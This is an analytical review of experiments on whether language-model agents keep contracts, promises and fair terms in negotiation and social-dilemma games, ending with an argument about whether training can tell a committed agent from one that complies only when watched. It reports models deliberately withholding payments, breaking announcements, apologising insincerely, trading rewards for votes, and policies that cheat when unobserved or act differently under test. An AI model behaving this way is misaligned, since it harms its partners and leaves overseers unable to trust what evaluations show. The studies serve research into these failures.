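The three models the researchers tested reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of those deals could be expected to leave one side worse off than no deal. None of the contracts covered what should happen if a delivery fell short, unless the researchers had prompted the models to consider such clauses.

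The researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves for the performance stage so that poor negotiating would not affect the results. They ran 4,860 games on these contracts. A language model played one side in 3,240 of them, and the reference agents played each other in the rest. The table shows how often each agent broke the contract first when its partner was a conditional complier.

| | As customer | As caterer |
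|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically behaved like the self-interested customer in the worked example, withholding the final payment once it had all the food. While the caterer was still complying, the model met its obligations in 83 per cent of payment weeks. It ended with an average of 366, compared with 344 for the conditional complier. The reference exploiter, which never paid, got 200, so GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than it at exploiting a conditional complier.

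This is close to the test of keeping agreements proposed at the start, in which the partner has done its part and a breach is profitable and safe. The customers had the money, and paying a bill takes no skill, so incompetence is unlikely to explain their breaches. In a preliminary analysis, Sajja and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning behind the breaches, and it classified 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

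Only 55.6 per cent of the caterers' breaches were deliberate. In the others, the caterer had run short of ingredients or cash, or had misread the contract. The breach rates therefore overstate the caterers' unwillingness to keep their word. But some caterers did break contracts to save money. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped.

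Difficult contracts don't explain the breaches either. In the games with unpredictable supplies, a careful caterer could satisfy some contracts 95 per cent of the time and others only 55 per cent, but the models broke both kinds about equally often. Clauses that allowed small shortfalls made little difference. Breaches also remained common when the researchers rewrote the catering job as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting.

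The models were better at protecting themselves. When a caterer delivered nothing, the customers stopped paying in at least 89.5 per cent of the games where they had the chance. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react. As a caterer, it lost an average of 19.6 on customers that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. A reasonable person in Rawls's sense doesn't have to keep supplying a cheat, so Claude's losses were imprudent and aren't evidence that it is fairer.

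### Were the models just following instructions?

The researchers had told the models to do as well for themselves as possible. In the customer's prompt, they included an instruction to perform the contract "in a way that maximizes your private utility" and listed $0 among the permitted payments. They did not mention that the contract was binding or that anyone would mind a breach. A defender of GPT-5.6 Sol could argue that it followed its instructions and that whoever wrote the prompt is to blame.

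But the prompt also told the model to perform the contract. A purchasing manager whose boss says to keep costs down doesn't normally take this as permission to stop paying suppliers for goods that have arrived. Instructions never cover everything, and a model's default behaviour shows what it does when they don't. The default also matters to the caterer, which can't see the customer's prompt.

The instruction can't explain the differences between models either, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received the same prompts and the same 180 contracts. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld something in nine games out of ten, so Claude must have passed up many of the same gains. Claude may have some attachment to keeping contracts, though not a consistent one, since it was the most likely of the three models to break them when playing a caterer.

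The best argument in the models' defence is how easily their behaviour changed. In one set of games, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. With these additions, unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. Telling the models to plan ahead had no significant effect, as one would expect if most of the customers' breaches were deliberate.

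Complying cost the models money. When the researchers combined the prohibition with the warning about future contracts, the customers' results fell towards those of the reference customer, and the caterers did substantially worse than the reference caterer. Gemini 3.6 Flash still did better than the reference customer, but only because it kept breaking contracts.

The warning about future contracts would also work on an agent with no sense of fairness. In the worked example, a customer that keeps the last $6 risks losing $170 on every later contract. By the earlier formula for repeated games, it has reason to pay if γ, the weight it puts on the next contract relative to this one, is at least about 0.03. The caterer gains $46 from its most profitable breach and loses $60 on every later contract, so it has reason to comply if its γ is at least about 0.43. Self-interest can therefore explain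 compliance after this warning, at least in a fairly patient agent.

The prohibition gives the agent no such incentive, so a model that complies with it is obeying its prompt. That obedience helps the agent's partner when the agent's principal is honest, but it doesn't protect the partner from a principal who leaves the prohibition out of the prompt.

Sajja and colleagues added these sentences to the original prompt, which still told the agent to maximise. Testing a prompt that simply asked the agent to carry out the contract would help to show how much of the default behaviour came from the instruction to maximise. Even so, a fair agent has to stay fair when it would gain by being unfair, and an ordinary instruction to do well is a mild test of that. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test in 90 per cent of games as a customer.

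### Promises that someone else made

The ContractSim agents had not negotiated the contracts they broke. Instead, a fresh copy of the model read a finished contract and was told that it had agreed to the terms. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a more serious version of the same problem. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games for three to five players. Each model read the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made and the other players' announcements, then chose its action in private. Across the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

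Some of these departures hurt nobody. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. Suppose an agent has announced 5 and another player has announced 2. If the agent keeps its word, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 5, or −4. If it drops to 2, it gets 2, and nobody else loses anything. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that everyone else did as announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

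| Type | Effect | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | The agent gains and the group is no worse off | Cutting wasted effort | 72.9% |
| Selfish | The agent gains and the group loses | Keeping money promised to a common pot | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | The agent doesn't gain but the group does | Ordering a cheaper dish when the bill is shared | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Neither the agent nor the group gains | Catching so many fish that the lake's stock collapses | 19.3% |

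The selfish departures are the most relevant to fairness. In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger of two Qwen3 models departed from their announcements 83 per cent of the time. An agent that always contributed nothing would have the same rate, because one announcement in six was zero. The smaller Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, never departed from its announcement in this game.

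The overall figure of 56.6 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six. An agent that ignored its own announcement would depart from it about half the time in the two-action games and five sixths of the time in the six-action games, which averages 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was also 66.7 per cent, so it seems to have treated its announcements as irrelevant rather than looked for promises it would gain by breaking.

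The models' explanations fit this reading. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 departures for awareness, from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning, such as noting that nobody could observe the choice). For most models, most departures scored low. But the prompt had asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model may have noticed the conflict and left it out. The ContractSim customers, whose prompts put the contract at the centre of the task, mostly knew when they were breaking it.

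The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers assigned the models' announcements, to give every model the same opportunities. They argue that a model which breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That doesn't follow, because a person may feel no duty to keep a promise someone else made for them and still keep the promises they choose to make. The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout, and nobody had given anything in return for the announcements. The results are good evidence that the models don't treat a stated commitment as binding just because it appears in the prompt, but much weaker evidence about agreements that a model has reached by bargaining.

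### Saying sorry and making it good

An agent that has let its partner down can still try to repair the relationship. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied what four models did next in a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. In the standard version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and its partner received 10.

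The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, gave a reason, and could write a message of up to 30 words. Each then read what the other had written and chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points as compensation.

The table covers cases in which one agent defected against a cooperating partner and then apologised. The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment and the last two from the second, which had 30 such cases for each model.

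| | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Apologies with compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always cooperated when they apologised. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73 per cent of the time when it apologised and 41 per cent when it didn't, so its apologies were a partial guide to its behaviour. After both sides had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it apologised (49 per cent of the time) than when it didn't (94 per cent).

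Mistral also apologised when it had been the victim. In all 30 such cases in the second experiment, it apologised, said that it wanted to rebuild trust, and then defected. Confusion may partly explain this apparent insincerity. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and Mistral's messages recommended that both sides choose Option A. Claude sometimes made the same mistake, proposing that both sides "cooperate" by choosing Option A and then choosing it. An agent that does this chooses the option it said it would, but wrongly describes that option as cooperation.

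These experiments come closer to testing real promises than those with assigned announcements, because the models wrote their own messages. Gemini promised to cooperate in the next round and did, though its partner defected. But Ufeoshi and colleagues give such exchanges as examples and don't count how often the models kept their promises. The researchers also invented the original offence, which broke no agreement. Since the prompt described the game as repeated, a prudent agent would have had self-interested reasons to make peace.

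Compensation was not a reliable sign of good faith, even though the agent paying it gives up points. Claude cooperated in only five of the 14 cases in which it had paid. Gemini's transfers averaged 5 points, enough to split a 10-point penalty equally, and its partner cooperated in all eight cases where Gemini paid. In the 22 cases where Gemini apologised without paying, it still cooperated every time, but its partner did so only four times. Gemini chose when to pay, so the payments may not have caused the difference in its partner's behaviour. Mistral paid in all 30 cases, and its partner defected in 29 of them.

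## Do stronger reasoners cooperate less, and can enforcement make up for it?

An agent has to reason fairly well to see that the last payment on a contract is the safe one to withhold, so one worry is that better reasoners will make worse partners. Some experiments seem to confirm this, though their results differ on which models misbehave and why. If nobody can rely on the agents themselves, the alternative is to enforce rules that make cheating unprofitable.

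### Reasoning models in a public goods game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put in its group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. The other group had no sanctions. The prompt included the rules and recent results but gave the agents no goal.

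If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. It therefore gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If the six others each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. But punishing also uses up the punisher's tokens, so each agent is better off leaving it to the others.

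The table compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free riding | Chose the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
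| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3 on average. They mostly enforced cooperation by punishing, whereas every model used rewards more than punishments.

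The models differed in their explanations as well as their contributions. o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama wrote that a full contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Llama's claim about its own payoff is false if only the payout from the pot is counted, because a contributor loses about 0.77 tokens for each token contributed, though Llama also expressed hope that others would reward it. Its contributions may therefore have come partly from an arithmetic mistake, and a model that calculated the payoff correctly might have kept its tokens.

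The results for o3-mini complicate the idea that stronger reasoners cooperate less, because its contributions rose with the amount of reasoning it did. At high reasoning effort, though, its agents lost so much to punishments that they averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. The researchers ran the high-effort setting and o1-preview only once each.

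### Helping that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the incentive not to cooperate. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always promptly asking for information, sending it and submitting its work.

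A model might fall short of 204 because it is unwilling to help or because it plays badly. To tell these apart, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, a model only had to answer them, so a low score suggested unwillingness. A low score suggested incompetence when the system answered all the requests, because the model then only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its work. The figures are percentages of the simple program's output.

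| | Unaided | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

By this measure, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were competent but unwilling to cooperate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing but not competent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both competence and willingness, and DeepSeek-R1 and especially GPT-4.1-mini fell short on both.

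The private notes that the agents wrote before acting support the conclusion about o3. In 39 per cent of its notes, o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. o3 was also the best haggler in the bilateral trade tournament described earlier, and it seems to have haggled in this game too, even though it had nothing to gain by doing so.

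The conclusion that o3-mini is unwilling to cooperate is less certain. Unaided, it answered 95 per cent of requests and reached half of the possible output, but only 17 per cent when the system made the requests. An unwilling agent shouldn't do so much worse because its partners ask for the right things. The larger number of requests may have overwhelmed it.

A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a completed task, almost tripled o3's output, to half of what was possible. GPT-5-mini gained more from an instruction that spelled out the steps, including sending information to agents who ask for it. GPT-5-mini may therefore have seemed unwilling partly because it failed to work out what cooperating required.

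Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its group's output, despite their paper's title. The correlation across the eight models was 0.16, so the results show that capability does not make models cooperate more, but not that more capable models cooperate less.

### Capability, training or prompt?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly by running the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning on and off. They put Gemini and four other models in four social dilemmas, each played once, and told every agent to maximise its own points. All the recent models defected almost every time, and switching off Gemini's reasoning made little difference. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated.

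A strong reasoner can also see that helping will cost it and help anyway. In an experiment from Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent could earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or give that up and pay a cost k to uncover a danger to its partner. The partner followed a script, so uncovering the danger always led the team to succeed. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Helping therefore benefited the agent only if

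α > 0.35 + k.

Suppose k is 0.1 and the agent's share is 0.3. If the agent helps, it gives up 0.45 and gets 0.3, while its partner gains 0.7. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from helping to not helping almost exactly where the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46 per cent of the time when helping left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 helped 98 per cent of the time. All three models had correctly identified which option left them better off, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference.

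Fable 5 looked like the most generous model with a scripted partner, but it was much less helpful when both agents were free to choose. It uncovered the danger in 56 per cent of episodes when doing so carried no direct penalty, and in 6 per cent when the penalty was 0.15. It mostly looked after itself, perhaps because its help no longer guaranteed success.

Training seems to best explain why models differ, because they behaved very differently under identical prompts, whether the prompt set no goal, told them to cooperate or listed their private payoffs. The prompt has a large effect on how much they cooperate overall. Instructions to maximise made nearly all the recent models defect in one-shot games, and one added sentence prevented most of the breaches in ContractSim. General capability explains much less. But none of these researchers trained one model in several ways and compared the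 results, so they can't identify which part of training matters. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on the written reasoning of other models, which would blur the old contrast between ordinary and reasoning models.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If a selfish prompt is enough to make most models defect, a partner who can't see the prompt needs some other protection. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of changing a game so that even selfish agents have reason to cooperate:

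- With repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did recently. In a fuller version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players can let a third party choose their move, and they know in advance how it will choose.
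- With contracts, players agree to pay each other depending on what each of them does.

In mediation, the least familiar mechanism, players can delegate their moves to a mediator. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A then never does worse by delegating than by defecting. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If B doesn't delegate, A gets the same either way, because the mediator defects for A.

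The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation where users kept switching to whichever models earned more.

| | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not tested |
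| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition drives out the more cooperative models when no mechanism supports cooperation, but when there is one, it drives out the models that aren't capable enough to benefit from cooperating. Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

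The models' stated reasons were mostly about their own payoffs and what a strategic player would do, and almost never about a dislike of inequality. Gains under contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45.

### Whoever writes the contract can take the gain

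In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) worked out the theory of such contracts for reinforcement learning agents. If A and B agree that a player who defects must pay the other 2.5, a lone defector in the earlier prisoner's dilemma ends up with 2.5 instead of 5, and its partner with 2.5 instead of 0. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

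The researchers proved a general version of this result. Self-interested agents will end up with the greatest possible total reward if one agent can propose any contract, the others can veto it, everyone can observe the whole game, and no agent makes threats it would not carry out. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that wants apples could offer to pay another for every patch of waste it clears.

But the theorem also allows the proposer to keep the entire gain. Without a contract, A and B each get 1. A can propose the contract above and add a signing fee of 2 that B must pay. Both then cooperate and earn 3 each, but after the fee B has 1, the same as without a contract, and A has 5. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is plainly unfair in many settings, though it wouldn't matter for a fleet of robots with one owner. B's veto protects it no more than the right to refuse protects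 the responder in an ultimatum game.

### Reputation among unequal groups

Reputation rules can also sustain cooperation that benefits only some of the agents. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a population split into a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority that differ only in their group labels. When two agents meet, one can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 5. An observer then rates the donor good or bad, and later donors can consider both the recipient's rating and the recipient's group.

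How well labels support cooperation depends on the rule for assigning them. Under stern judging, a donor is labelled good if it helps a good agent or refuses a bad one, and bad if it does the opposite. Under simple standing, a donor is labelled bad only if it refuses a good agent. Smit and Santos analysed all 256 rules of this kind, including those that judge an agent's treatment of its own group differently from its treatment of outsiders. Stern judging and simple standing both supported high, equally shared cooperation.

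Some of the biased rules supported a different stable pattern, in which majority agents help only each other and minority agents help nobody. Since 81 per cent of random encounters are between two majority agents, donors would still help about four times out of five. An observer who measured only the rate of cooperation would think the system was working well, although the minority received nothing. The minority can't fix this alone, because it can't sustain cooperation even among its own members when majority agents always refuse to help. The majority, however, can keep cooperating even if minority agents always refuse.

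Smit and Santos then trained 50 agents, five of them in the minority, with Q-learning. Fewer rules led to fair cooperation than the theory had predicted, even after they raised the benefit to 10. Stern judging still worked well, but when the benefit was smaller, its success depended on how many agents started out cooperative. A shorter report on the project, Smit and Santos's *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), describes a mixed rule that uses stern judging within groups and counts helping as good between groups. Populations under this rule sometimes learned fair cooperation, but often only the majority benefited.

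A rule that ignores groups may not be enough either. In preliminary work, *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2023) found that agents under such a rule could still learn to cooperate with one group sooner than with the other. One likely reason is that agents meet members of the larger group more often, so they have more chances to learn how to treat them.

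### Managers, wages and elections

Reputation systems and contracts enforce their rules automatically. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead gave one of the agents the job of enforcement. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with instructions to maximise their own earnings. The researchers added institutions one at a time. They counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed even one token out of 20.

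With no messages and no manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed in nearly every round, though usually only half their tokens. Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of rounds and Qwen Plus never did. Allowing public messages raised the six models' average contribution rate from 59 to 92 per cent. Private messages alone raised it only to 70 per cent, perhaps because agents used them to make side deals rather than set a public standard.

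The researchers then appointed a manager, who could see each contribution and had ten tokens a round for punishments. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, and five punishment tokens take away 15, so the manager could make free riding unprofitable for two workers at a time. Under a manager, Grok always contributed and Qwen contributed 56 to 76 per cent of the time. Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement for this, but these groups could also exchange messages, and messages alone had already raised Grok's contribution rate to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62.

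Groups that mixed different models provide better evidence for enforcement, because they could exchange messages both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one that didn't. Managers had less effect on honesty, and Qwen still announced contributions that it didn't make.

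Only Claude and Qwen privately offered rewards for votes when the manager was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did so when the manager earned five tokens a round. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok were completely honest when punishments were public, but broke 2 to 4 per cent of their promises when the researchers hid who had imposed a punishment. Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their first elected manager, and mixed groups did so in only four of 48 elections.

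Small differences in these results may be noise. The researchers ran each setting only five times, and Gemini contributed in 96 per cent of rounds in one experiment but 55.5 per cent in another with apparently identical conditions.

### Does enforcement make a fair disposition unnecessary?

There is a strong case that enforcement can make up for a lack of fairness. People buy bread from strangers every day without asking whether the baker has a sense of justice. Kant thought that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent. Tewolde and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents. Training or prompting a model to be decent protects its partners only if every developer and user does it, while a good mechanism works even on agents that care only about themselves. Nor does anyone have to find out what an agent is really like. On this view, A's partner in the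 ten-unit job needs only a payment service that holds the client's money and releases five units to each of them, even if A is unfair.

The payment service solves that problem completely, but only because someone foresaw it. The theorem about contracts assumes the parties can write a payment for every situation and every combination of actions. Real contracts have many gaps, as did the ones the ContractSim models negotiated. A badly chosen rule can even create new ways to cheat. For example, if the game allowed agents to dump waste, an agent paid for each patch it clears would have a reason to dump more. When the rules don't cover a situation, a fair agent can ask what the agreement was for, whereas a purely prudent one will look for what the rules allow.

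Enforcement also makes fairness depend on whoever makes and applies the rules. A payment service will release nine units to A and one to B as reliably as five to each. The proposer of a contract can keep the whole gain, the majority can be content with a biased reputation rule, and a manager can sell rewards for votes. Adding a supervisor only moves the problem to the supervisor. Someone has to want the terms to be fair, but it may be enough if the system's designers do, even if not every agent does.

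Finally, sanctions work only on a party that has something to lose and can't escape them. A bad reputation does little to deter an agent whose owner can relaunch it under a new name. A fine usually comes out of the principal's account, so it changes the agent's behavior only if the principal or developer modifies the agent in response.

### When there is no need to cooperate

Philosophers have long thought that justice depends on something like this last condition. In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that rules of justice are useful only in certain circumstances. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property, and if people were starving, they would ignore it. Hume also imagined creatures among us who were so weak that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently but would not, strictly speaking,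 owe them justice.

Rawls called these conditions the circumstances of justice. In his version, people share a territory and have roughly similar powers, so no one can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can unite to block anyone's plans. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so scarce that it breaks down. These conditions give even self-interested people reason to accept fair terms.

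Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry that the facts may not hold for artificial persons, the future systems they imagine with both of Rawls's moral powers. Such a system could copy itself to get more work done, whereas a human would need partners. It might last indefinitely, and it would need electricity and computing power instead of food and shelter. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city. An artificial person might likewise be able to cooperate on fair terms but not need to.

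Today's agents are far from that position. They run on computers that other people own, and they usually act for principals who need customers, suppliers and a good reputation. Even a much more independent system would compete with everyone else for electricity and chips, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this would create the mutual dependence that Rawls assumed. The balance of power could also shift gradually. Long before any agent becomes godlike, a large company's agents may deal with individuals who have no practical way to punish them, which would put those individuals in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures.

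Hume's conclusion troubles many philosophers because it seems to leave those who most need justice without its protection. Rawls's two moral powers suggest a way to resist it. An agent with a sense of justice would have a reason to hand over B's five units even if it neither needed nor feared anything from B.

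## Can training or testing tell commitment from prudent compliance?

To get an agent that pays B without needing or fearing anything from B, a developer would probably reward it in training for paying and penalise it for keeping the money. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that nobody can know that such training has produced more than an agent that pays when someone might catch it cheating. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the paper, adds that training can favour an agent that cheats in private.

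### Norms as prices

The argument starts from the premise that, in reinforcement learning, a norm reaches an agent only through the scores developers give its behaviour in some episodes, or runs of a task. Many developers also write their norms down for the model, and editing the document can change the model's behaviour without retraining. Baum and colleagues reply that scored behaviour still shapes what the model does with the document. A model that treats the rules as binding will get the same score as one that follows them only when it benefits from doing so, wherever the developers would catch a violation.

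The next premise is that a score can't teach an agent that a reason doesn't count. Suppose an agent negotiates by email and must not disclose the private messages it handles. This norm covers every form of disclosure, including forwarding, quoting and paraphrasing. Under it, the chance to close a deal doesn't count in favour of disclosure at all, though another norm can still override it, for example if a message reveals a threat to someone's safety. A reward can't express this exclusion because it combines the gain from the deal and the penalty for disclosure in one score, so a valuable enough deal could outweigh the penalty.

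An agent that holds a norm as a price will break it when the gain is large enough. If g is the gain, c the penalty and p the chance that someone notices, breaking the norm pays when

g > p × c.

With a penalty of 10 and a 30 per cent chance that someone notices, the expected penalty is 3, which deters A only from keeping less than 3. A would therefore keep B's five units. If someone always notices, the penalty deters A from keeping less than 10, so it pays B. But on a bigger job, where B's share is twenty units, A would keep the money despite the certain penalty. A developer can raise the penalty, but a larger gain can always exceed it.

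Training also penalises only the violations that somebody notices. Suppose it includes 100 deals in which A holds five units of B's money, and A's reward includes whatever it keeps. Reviewers check 30 of the deals and penalise every theft they find. The table shows how much more reward A earns than if it always paid B.

| A's policy | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays B | 0 | 0 |
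| Always keeps the money | 200 | −100 |
| Pays only in deals that reviewers check | 350 | 350 |

Doubling the penalty makes indiscriminate theft a losing policy but has no effect on an agent that can tell which deals reviewers check. Random checks would make those deals harder to identify, but the agent would still face an expected penalty like the 3 above.

The prudent policy earns more here because the training rewards A for money. Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for how strongly training rewards success at the task. In some episodes an agent can succeed only through a violation that nobody notices, and there the training favours the agent that commits it. Their last premise about training is that, after release, agents mostly act where nobody scores them and can often tell. Deployed agents can also choose tools and channels that leave fewer traces, and they may face larger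 gains than any in training. The researchers see the many recent reports of models behaving differently under test as the expected result of such training, not as a malfunction.

### What the training record can't show

For each episode e, let ω(e) be 1 if the developers score it and 0 if they don't. Let ν(e) be 1 if the scoring would register a violation in that episode and 0 otherwise. Violations can't register in unscored episodes, so ν(e) ≤ ω(e). A committed policy, π_C, keeps the norm in every episode. A prudent policy, π_P, keeps it wherever it expects ν(e) to be 1 and otherwise does whatever best serves its task.

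Suppose π_P judges ν correctly. The training objective L depends only on the records of scored episodes, and a violation appears in those records only if ν is 1. Both policies comply in exactly those episodes, so both incur the same total penalty:

penalty(π_C) = penalty(π_P) = 0.

If π_P also happens to comply in every scored episode, and otherwise does the same things there as π_C, then

L(π_C) = L(π_P),

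and no adjustment based on L can favour one over the other. All their differences lie where ω is 0. In plain words, a record of good conduct under observation fits an honest agent and a careful cheat equally well.

Developers can't collect records of what A does when nobody is recording, because collecting them changes the situation. They can usually fill other gaps in training data by gathering more, as when a model has seen too few night-time photographs. Here they can only stage deals that look private. If A steals in one of these, it isn't committed to dealing fairly, but if it pays, it may have recognised the test.

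### Where the argument stops short

None of this shows which policy a given training run produces. *Norms at a Price* leaves that to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A preference for simple solutions would favour the committed policy, which doesn't have to work out whether anyone is watching, whereas a tendency to reuse existing abilities would favour the prudent one, since models can already work this out to some extent. The later version argues that goal pressure makes the prudent policy more likely, but Baum and colleagues claim to know only the direction of this effect, not its size.

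The size depends on developers' choices. If the reward in the 100 deals didn't count B's money as A's gain, always paying would score as well as paying only under review. Developers could also reward an agent for stopping and reporting that it can't finish a task honestly. Baum and colleagues recommend this, although they expect it to make violations rarer rather than impossible.

The premise that models learn norms as penalties for violations also doesn't cover every kind of training. In supervised training, a model imitates examples or learns from documents that explain a norm, and nobody penalizes violations. Language models learn a great deal this way before and after reinforcement learning. Baum and colleagues concede this exception in a footnote, but they point out that such data also contain no record of what the model does unobserved. Their claim about missing evidence therefore still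 holds for supervised training.

They also concede that something like a constraint might form inside a network, though nothing in the objective selects for it. This damages their argument more than they allow. Suppose one version of A never treats B's money as available, and another assigns a penalty of 10 to taking it. If no gain in training exceeds 10, the two behave identically and earn identical rewards. The training record therefore can't show that A treats the norm as a penalty to weigh against gains, just as it can't show whether an agent is prudent or committed. The reward certainly includes the penalty, but a policy need not contain a copy of the reward that shaped it.

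There is still a strong argument that developers can't certify from good scores that an agent has a fair disposition. The argument that agents have an unfair one is weaker, but developers have some reason to fear such a disposition when they reward success heavily and check little.

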